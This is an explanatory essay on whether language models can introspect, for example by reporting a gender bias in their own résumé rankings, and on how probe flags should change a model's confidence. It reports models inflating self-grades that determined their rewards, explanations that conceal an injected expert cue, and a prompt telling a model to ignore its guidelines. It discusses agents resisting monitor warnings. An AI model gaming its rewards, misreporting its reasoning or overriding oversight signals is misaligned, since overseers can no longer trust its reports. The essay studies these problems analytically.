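Later research suggests that models often detect that something is wrong without identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the injection experiment in large open models. The models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. This kind of introspection would be of limited use to a biased model, which might detect that something had affected its ranking without identifying gender as the cause or determining which way to correct.

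*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions whether the models detect injections or just unusual states. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected a concept, so either ability would produce the same results. The study added trials that pushed the model toward a concept through the prompt alone, without editing its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection.

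An alarm for unusual states could still be useful even if it can't identify the cause. But a bias the model acquired in training is part of how it ordinarily reads a résumé, so the alarm may never go off. This seems a more serious limit than the 20% success rate, which could improve as models do.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also re-examined an experiment that comes close to giving a model readings of its own activations. Researchers had scored short descriptions of actions by how far they moved a model's activations along one direction, then sorted the scores into two groups. They showed the model labeled examples from each group and asked it to label new ones. Llama 3.1 8B did this well, but it could have done so by recognizing which actions were wrong rather than by consulting its own activations, because the direction came from a probe for ethical violations. When the new study used a probe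 trained on shuffled labels, whose direction had no such meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

Similarly, if an engineer showed the hiring model its past rankings, marked with the probe's flags, the model might predict the next flag just by noticing career breaks.

Some of the evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own outputs without reasoning at length, for instance which word would come fifth in an answer. On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it. This is evidence of some private access, though a model could predict that it would rank Dana first without knowing that gender was the reason. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's four conditions and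 argues that, before they answer, models process information about their internal state and regulate whether to express it. If so, they do more than turn an impulse into words, but the evidence again comes from injected disturbances.

A disturbance may also be unusually easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed one of nine sentences in a model's input and asked the model to identify it. In the most favorable setting, the model was right 89.6% of the time and a simple probe 99.1% of the time. A probe did better than chance even on networks with random weights. They conclude that success at this task needn't mean that a model has broad access to its own computation.

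*Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking models to rate their own emotional states numerically changed those states, and that the ratings mostly matched the state after the question. This could also be a problem for a recruiter who asks a model whether gender swayed its ranking, because the recruiter wants to know about the model's state when it ranked the candidates.

### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

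Suppose the hiring model outputs, "I may have favored Dana because she is a woman." This could be true even if the model detected nothing. It may have been trained on articles about bias in hiring models, and it may output the same sentence after every ranking. Similarly, someone who has read about common mental shortcuts can guess that she is using one without noticing it.

*Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how a model's accurate self-report can mislead an experimenter. To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. In causal bypassing, the change causes the model to report the new state accurately, but not through the state itself. For example, researchers might train a model to make risky choices and then find that it describes itself as a risk-taker.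 The training may have taught it the behavior and the self-description separately.

This matters for self-doubt because a self-report that doesn't depend on the state it describes may be accurate when tested but wrong later. If further training removed the model's tendency to take risks but left its self-description unchanged, its reports would still describe it as a risk-taker.

Morris and Plunkett originally thought that Lindsey's experiment avoided the problem. He had injected concepts such as text in capital letters, which seemed unlikely to make a model say that someone had injected a thought unless it had noticed. A commenter on their essay replied with a case in which you are writing a play and someone bets you $1,000 that you can't work in the word "aardvark" naturally. In one scene, a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything, so you have the patient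 say yes, he sees an aardvark. You include the "yes" only so that the patient can mention the aardvark. An injected concept might likewise make a model more likely to talk about that concept, and saying that it had detected a thought would give it a way to bring the concept up.

Lindsey tried a version of the prompt that let a model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model then didn't need to say yes in order to mention the injected concept, but its success rate was still 18%. This is good evidence against the commenter's explanation, though 50 trials are not conclusive. Morris and Plunkett suggest a harder test, in which the experimenter says that the injected thoughts will be about one concept and then injects another. A model that says yes only so that it can mention the injected concept should then tend to say no.

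Researchers also disagree about how much it matters if a report does depend on the state it describes. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a model's report of its own temperature as introspection, in a lightweight sense, if there is a suitable causal connection between the two. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) replies that such reports are easy to mislead. Asking for "a crazy sentence" often led models to report a high temperature when it was low. Models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. The second paper's standard is more useful to the recruiter, because a report adds no new evidence if she could infer the same thing from the model's output.

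### Checking a self-report from the inside

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for differences inside the network between grounded and ungrounded reports. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine. Each character gave random weights to five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data included only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, to state the weights.

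Early in training, the weights revealed by the model's choices had a correlation of .82 with the true weights, but only .25 with the weights the model stated. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83. The model learned to act on its preferences well before it could describe them accurately, and it was never trained to describe them. The 4B and 8B versions also learned to choose well, but the weights they stated ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so anyone who used such a report to correct a bias would tend to make it worse.

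The researchers then measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 models that reported accurately, the two patterns had an average similarity of .34, compared with .08 in 32 that didn't. This suggests that the accurate models used some of the same machinery for both tasks, as they would if their reports were grounded. The test doesn't require anyone to understand what the report says. That would be valuable if the test worked on ordinary models. So far, it has worked on models the researchers trained for the purpose, with preferences much simpler than a bias in hiring.

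Ordinary explanations give less reason for optimism. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three of the four models tested then gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. But one model attributed its answer to the expert in only 6.4% of its explanations, and the other three did so in at most 1.8%.

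The sentence might still have influenced the explanations without being mentioned, so Eftekharizadeh searched the activations for evidence of this. In the most promising case, changing a direction associated with the cited answer affected the explanation more than changing a random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the apparent evidence of a grounded explanation had nothing to do with which answer the expert had supposedly chosen.

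### Identifying the state without the report

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that a model's statement about itself counts as testimony only if it refers to the model that produces it and is partly caused by the state it describes. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the second condition, because the recording would sound the same in any weather.

Training can turn a model's self-description into something like that recording. Šekrst found no instance of "as an AI language model" in 383 billion tokens of ordinary text from one collection, but about 2,664 per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to train a chat version of OLMo 2, an open model. That version denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst treats both the denials and the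 claims as evidence of how people trained the model rather than of what is going on inside it. Her models are far smaller than current commercial ones, but her reasoning also applies to a hiring model whose developers rewarded it for saying that it treats all candidates equally, when they couldn't see whether that was true.

Steering doesn't automatically solve this problem. Šekrst discusses an experiment in which researchers built a direction from the difference between a model's claims and denials of consciousness, and found that steering along it changed what the model claimed. She argues that this shows only that the report depends on whatever inside the model leads up to it. To show that the report depends on the state it describes, researchers have to identify that state by some means other than the reports it is supposed to explain.

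Suppose the engineer collects answers in which the hiring model reports gender bias and answers in which it reports none, and takes the difference between their average activations. Steering along this direction would probably produce more reports of bias, whether or not gender affects the model's rankings. It would be better to find a direction using résumés that differ only in the candidate's gender, and to confirm that steering along it changes the rankings. She could then check whether the model reports bias more often when gender has more influence on its rankings. If it does, the recruiter has some reason to trust these reports, but only because the engineer has already examined the model's activations.

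## How far to lower confidence, and what to do next

Suppose the hiring model correctly understands the report that a probe has flagged its ranking. It still has to decide how much to lower its confidence that Dana is the strongest candidate. Vavova thinks no general rule can settle this, because the strength of a reason to become less confident doesn't determine how much less confident to become. But the amount is easy to calculate once someone has measured how likely the bias is and how much damage it does.

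### From a reading to a new confidence

Let b be the probability that gender swayed the ranking. Suppose the model's first choice really is the strongest candidate 60% of the time when gender sways a ranking, and 95% of the time when it doesn't. The model's confidence in Dana should be the average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each situation is:

b × 0.60 + (1 − b) × 0.95.

If gender sways one ranking in ten, b is 0.1 before any reading, and the model should be about 92% confident. Suppose a probe then flags the ranking, and that it flags 80% of swayed rankings and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 rankings, it would flag 80 of the 100 swayed ones and 90 of the other 900. The probability of bias therefore rises to 80/170, or 47%, and the model's confidence should fall to about 79%. If the probe had not flagged the ranking, the probability of bias would have fallen to about 2%,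 and confidence should have risen to 94%.

The drop is modest because even a biased ranking usually has the right person at the top, so a model certain of the bias should still be 60% confident in Dana. Christensen's Alicia is in a simpler position because she knows that she took the drug. So b is 1 for her, and her confidence goes to .7, the success rate of people on that drug.

Vavova's participant doesn't know whether priming has impaired her. In a footnote, Vavova says that a 70% chance of priming should worry her much more than a 30% chance, though even 30% gives her some reason to worry. With the accuracy figures above, a 30% chance would leave her about 85% confident and a 70% chance about 71%.

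By the same calculation, a weak reason for self-doubt can call for a bigger drop in confidence than a strong one. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of being biased, but the bias would only reduce its accuracy from 95% to 93%. Another has a 10% chance of a bias that would reduce its accuracy from 95% to 50%. The first model should lower its confidence from 95% by about 2 points, and the second by 4.5 points.

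Engineers have to get the accuracy figures from other rankings, such as rankings of résumés they wrote so that one candidate is clearly the best. The model can't use its view that Dana's résumé is excellent to adjust the figures, because that would rely on the reasoning in doubt. The calculation also assumes that a flag is relevant to Dana's merit only because it indicates the bias. If the probe also detects other mistakes, the model needs separate accuracy figures for flagged and unflagged rankings.

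A model that had not accounted for bias might start at 95% confidence rather than 92%. Its confidence should then fall by 16 points, but 3 or 4 of those points account for one ranking in ten being biased, and the model should have subtracted them before anyone ran the probe.

The direction of the bias affects the accuracy figures too. Suppose the bias favors women and the model has ranked Martin first. A man ranked first despite that bias is probably a strong candidate, so such rankings might be right 98% of the time. A flag would then slightly raise the model's confidence in Martin, to about 96%. So an adverse reading, though always evidence about the process, isn't always a reason to lower confidence in the result.

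### A second flag

Suppose a second probe with the same error rates also flags the ranking. If its errors are independent of the first probe's, its flag again multiplies the odds of bias by 8. The probability of bias then rises from 47% to about 88%, and the model's confidence in Dana should fall to about 64%.

Suppose instead that both engineers trained their probes on the same labels, and the second probe repeats the first one's result three times in four and works independently the rest of the time. After the first probe has flagged a ranking, the second also flags it 95% of the time if gender swayed the ranking (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) and 77.5% of the time if it didn't (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1). The second flag therefore multiplies the odds of bias by only about 1.2. The probability of bias rises to 52%, and confidence falls to 77%.

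| Second probe | Chance that it also flags | If it flags: bias, confidence | If it doesn't flag: bias, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 43% | 88%, 64% | 16%, 89% |
| Repeats the first three times in four | 86% | 52%, 77% | 16%, 89% |

A second flag from the related probe has little effect on confidence, but the absence of one has as much effect as it would from an independent probe. The two probes' results can differ only when the related probe isn't repeating the first, so a different result is always independent evidence, though the results don't differ very often.

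Philosophers have debated the same problem for human opinion. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats on a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other. The student would have reason to side with Beth and Chad, except that she saw Chad copy from Beth. On Barnett's account, if learning one opinion would let you predict a second with certainty, the second depends completely on the first and adds no support.

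In Barnett's more extreme example, one person judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of people judge by how it struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. The one person decides that the chicken is female, and the millions decide that it's male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions together are only one application of one method. Similarly, a thousand probes that always reproduced the same labelling rule would provide no more evidence than one.

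Jennifer Lackey, whom Barnett is answering, objects that Chad's copying may have some value as evidence. If he checked Beth's answer before copying it, he added a check that Anna's answer never had. If he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. *When experts disagree*, by Coady, also denies that Alvin Goldman's principle, that opinions add nothing unless they are independent, is true in general. Barnett accepts that Chad's answer carries weight in both of Lackey's cases, and he is sympathetic to the reply that checking makes it partly independent of Beth's.

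The disagreement matters less once we treat dependence as a matter of degree. A laboratory that reuses another's labels without looking at them is like Chad copying blindly, while one that first checks a sample of the labels gives the recruiter a little more evidence. Either way, engineers can measure how much the second probe adds by running both probes on rankings already known to be biased or unbiased. Out of 1,000 unbiased rankings, the first probe should flag about 100 by mistake. If the second probe flags about 10 of those 100, its false flags are independent of the first probe's. If it flags about 78, they are closely related. The engineers then need to make the same comparison on biased rankings.

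The amount of overlap doesn't show its cause, however. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe a patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have looked at the same test results, trained in the same way, or talked to each other. Any of these would make their diagnoses agree, but the effects can differ when circumstances change. Two probes may likewise agree because they read the same activations, because they learned from the same labels, or because one engineer adjusted her threshold until her probe matched the other. New labels would help if the cause was shared labels, but might make little difference in the other two cases.

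Intuition is a poor guide to combining evidence. Pilditch and colleagues report that people fail to notice how much evidence is redundant when sources share it. For independent testimony, some writers on argumentation have recommended treating a conclusion as only as strong as the strongest single piece of evidence for it. Under that rule, the second independent flag, or a hundred more, would leave the probability of bias at 47%.

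Dependence can even be an advantage. If an auditor sees the first probe's reading, combines it with her own inspection, and reports only her overall judgment, her report may be worth more to someone who hasn't seen the reading than a report from an auditor who worked alone. But Pilditch and colleagues also argue that the standard Bayesian tools break down when many sources communicate with one another, for reasons beyond the length of the calculations. A company can calculate the effect of two probes that share labels, but it should be much less confident about a figure for a dozen auditors who have been discussing the model for months.

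### Possible errors in the tool

The calculation already includes the probe's 10% rate of false flags. If the model then gave a flag less weight because the probe might be wrong, it would count the probe's errors twice.

The probe might also be broken in a way that the tests didn't reveal. Suppose a broken probe flags 17% of rankings at random, about as many as a working one flags. If the model assigns a 5% chance to the probe being broken, a flag makes bias 45% likely rather than 47%, and the model's confidence in Dana still rounds to 79%.

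Suppose a technician admits that he tossed a coin to decide whether to install a working probe or a broken one. This is like Vavova's Probable BIV case, except that the doubt is about the probe. A flag now makes bias only 29% likely, and the model should be 85% confident in Dana. A 50% chance that the probe is broken weakens the evidence from its flag but doesn't cancel it, and the mere possibility that it is broken hardly weakens that evidence.

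Evidence about this particular ranking can have a larger effect, for instance if the probe tends to respond to career breaks and Dana has had one. Vavova gives a similar example of a legitimate reply, about the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961.

Cohen later noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and those who had studied at Harvard to reject it. He worried that he accepted it only because of where he had studied. Vavova says he could have worried less if he had known, say, that Harvard's leading critic of the distinction was a mesmerizing teacher and Oxford's leading defender a bore. That would be a reason to think Harvard students were more likely to have adopted their teacher's opinion uncritically, and it doesn't depend on whether the distinction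 is sound.

The same rule applies when the probe finds nothing. The probe misses 20% of biases, so the probability of bias falls from 10% to 2% rather than to zero. The 2% already accounts for a possible miss, so that possibility isn't new evidence of bias. Even if the model learned that the probe misses most biases of this kind, the probability would only rise back toward 10%.

Otherwise an agent could dismiss every flag by saying that the tool might be wrong, and an anxious engineer could do the same with every clean reading by saying that the tool might have missed something.

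### Whether an agent should obey its own doubts

So far, the model's confidence has moved smoothly with the evidence, but many systems need a simpler decision, such as whether to keep or withdraw a conclusion. One rule, which Agolli calls the veto, is to withdraw any conclusion that the agent itself judges unjustified. Agolli argues that this rule can make an agent worse at correcting its mistakes.

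In Agolli's main example, an agent inspects a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed. The evaluator doesn't identify an error, and this time the warning is mistaken. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment, which is Agolli's term for the part of the agent that judges its own conclusions, but it still believes that the function is unsafe.

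Agolli doesn't think the requirements of rationality settle what the agent should do, since right-reason theorists and level-splitters deny that the belief must always be revised. But he finds a better defense of the veto in Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's work. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones can either obey them all or ignore them all. If most warnings are accurate, it will do better to obey them. Ignoring only the misleading ones would be better still, but a person could do that only if she were sensitive to mistakes she hadn't noticed.

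He replies that an AI agent might have that kind of sensitivity, because its self-assessment may lack some of the information the agent contains and uses. He calls an agent "dissociated" if a signal about the soundness of its reasoning affects what it keeps, but when it judges whether it is justified, it has access to neither that signal nor any record of how well its choices about what to keep have turned out. Such an agent might be right to resist a warning even though it couldn't explain why.

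### A thousand warnings

Agolli supports this with an invented example. An agent receives 1,000 warnings about its conclusions, 900 accurate and 100 misleading. It gains one point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps, loses one for each ill-founded one it keeps, and scores nothing for any it gives up. The agent scores 0 if it follows every warning and 100 − 900 = −800 if it ignores them all.

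Suppose the agent now has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 well-founded ones and 45 ill-founded ones and scores +50, which is better than obeying every warning.

The self-assessment can't see the signal, but it has a clue of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. Agolli distributes the 1,000 cases like this:

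| Internal signal | Self-assessment's clue | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favorable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unfavorable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favorable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavorable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion when its clue is favorable and rejects it otherwise. It is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but the veto would still reduce the agent's score from 50 to 37. The veto changes the outcome only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. That happens in the 101 cases in the second row, and in 57 of them the conclusion is well-founded.

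A monitor's general record can't justify giving it the power to overrule a system, because the cases in which it does so aren't typical. Someone has to measure how often the monitor is right in those cases.

Agolli also calculates that, because the ill-founded conclusions outnumber the well-founded ones by nine to one, the internal signal must be more than nine times as likely to accompany a well-founded conclusion as an ill-founded one for the agent to score above zero. In his example it is 19 times as likely. If the signal appeared for 90% of the well-founded conclusions and 10% of the ill-founded ones, the agent would keep 90 of each and score zero.

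The requirement is stricter if the agent already knows that its self-assessment has rejected the conclusion. The rejected cases are 880 ill-founded conclusions and only 60 well-founded ones, so to justify resisting the self-assessment, the signal must be more than about 15 times as likely to accompany a well-founded conclusion as an ill-founded one. A signal that looks adequate across all the warnings may be too weak in these cases.

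### What the example assumes

Agolli lists several assumptions behind his figures. Keeping an ill-founded conclusion lowers the score by as much as keeping a well-founded one raises it, the self-assessment approves any conclusion it rates as more likely than not to be well-founded, and he chose how often the two clues occur together. In his example, every well-founded conclusion is also true and every ill-founded one is false, which lets the scores measure accuracy as well.

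The result is sensitive to these choices. If the penalty for keeping a bad conclusion were more than about 2.1 points, the agent would do better to follow every warning. The same would be true if more than 95% of the warnings were accurate, because the signal would then save fewer good conclusions than bad ones.

The signal is also stronger than any in the evidence so far. A yes-or-no signal with these rates has an AUC of .95. Orgad and colleagues' probe scored .85 on Mistral's answers to trivia questions, and the probes on newer Gemma models scored between .59 and .66. If a signal's readings followed bell curves of equal width, the agent would gain at most about 11 points instead of 50 with an AUC of .85, and almost nothing with an AUC of .66. Those probes measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound.

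The gender probe from earlier in this section wouldn't be good enough either. A sound ranking is only 4.5 times as likely as a biased one to go unflagged. If an agent kept every unflagged ranking from a set of 900 biased and 100 sound ones, it would keep 180 biased and 90 sound, and score −90.

Agolli admits that no one has shown a current system to fit his description. Experiments support parts of the description separately, but no one has found a model that fits all of it. After a credible warning, such a model would have a signal of sound reasoning that influences what it keeps but not how it judges itself.

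He proposes a test in which researchers alter the suspected signal and leave the warning alone. This should change which conclusions a dissociated agent keeps but not its opinion of them. Changing the evaluator's record should do the opposite, at least when the signal is strong.

Even if such agents exist, it isn't clear that they should stay in conflict with themselves. An engineer who has measured the signal and found it reliable could give the self-assessment access to it, as Agolli recommends. In the 101 disputed cases, the self-assessment would then give the conclusion a 56% chance of being well-founded, and the conflict would disappear. An engineer who hasn't measured the signal has no grounds for thinking that the agent's resistance is a skill rather than stubbornness. The argument is therefore a good reason for designers not to build in an automatic veto, but it doesn't justify a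 model in ignoring an adverse reading.

It also doesn't conflict with Christensen's principle. If an agent's past decisions to keep its conclusions have usually been right when checked against the facts, that record is a fact about its reasoning, and the agent may use it. Horowitz's model had no such record, and judged itself unbiased by counting its own rankings as correct.

### Why agreement isn't the goal

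A developer might try to avoid the conflict by rewarding a model whenever its conclusions agree with its self-assessments. Agolli objects that the model could reach agreement by making either one worse. In his example, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. Training for agreement might lead the agent to drop the conclusion, or it might change the self-assessment so that it accepts the conclusion.

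An agent can't tell from the conflict alone which repair it needs. Suppose two agents each keep 140 conclusions that their self-assessments reject, and 95 of these conclusions are well-founded for the first agent but only 45 for the second. The veto would lower the first agent's score by 50 points and raise the second's by 50, although both have the same pattern of disagreement.

Asking a model to think again doesn't reliably help either. Agolli cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. He also cites work by Africa and Ting, who found that models inflated their own grades when those grades determined their rewards.

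### Choosing between four responses

Agolli thinks a negative self-assessment is a good reason to examine a conclusion, but justifies automatic withdrawal only if there is evidence that withdrawal improves the agent's judgment in the disputed cases. He extends the example to show why checking can be better. Suppose the agent reports the conclusions it keeps, each report is scored as before, and the agent can give up 0.2 points to find out whether a conclusion is well-founded before reporting it. It should check the 101 disputed conclusions, since 44 of them are bad, but not the 39 that its self-assessment approves, since only one of them is bad.

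Reporting all 140 without checking would earn 50 points. Checking the disputed ones first earns 73.8, even after the deduction for checking. The self-assessment's flags are therefore useful, even though the agent would be wrong to withdraw everything flagged.

The same scoring applies to Dana. If q is the probability that she is the strongest candidate, acting on the ranking at once is worth 2q − 1 on average, and withdrawing it is worth 0. Checking first is worth q − 0.2 on average, if the check is always right and the recruiter drops a ranking that fails it.

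| Evidence | Confidence in Dana | Act at once | Check first | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 92% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0 |
| One flag | 79% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Two flags, related probes | 77% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Two flags, independent probes | 64% | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |

One flag is just enough to make the check worthwhile. A second flag from an independent probe makes the case for checking much stronger, but withdrawing is still the worst choice. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is greater than the loss from making the check, so a check with a loss below 0.085 would be worth making even without a flag.

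What a check tests matters as well as how much effort it takes. Swapping the candidates' names takes little effort, but it tests only for bias. To check whether Dana is the strongest candidate, the recruiter would have to read the résumés herself.

Higher stakes change what the recruiter should do, but not how confident the model should be. If wrongly choosing Dana lost five points instead of one, acting immediately after one flag would have an expected value of about −0.29 points. The recruiter should then check, or withdraw the ranking if she can't check in time. The model should still be 79% confident in Dana. Agolli makes the same distinction when he says that a doubt can have more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes.

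Withdrawing a conclusion is easier to justify when the evidence identifies the mistake. The auditing agent's conclusion depended entirely on identifiers that weren't unique, so nothing supported it once the self-assessment revealed this. A probe's flag is more like the evaluator's warning about the software library, since it raises the probability that there is a mistake without showing where it is.

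The model can also keep the ranking and report its doubt, which usually takes little effort and lets someone with better information decide what to do. But if it reports only that it is 79% confident, a recruiter who has also seen the flag might lower the figure again, not realizing that the model has already accounted for it. The model should report that it was 92% confident before the flag and 79% afterward. If a second flag came from a probe with the same labels, it should report that too. The recruiter can then decide whether to read the résumés before inviting anyone to an interview.
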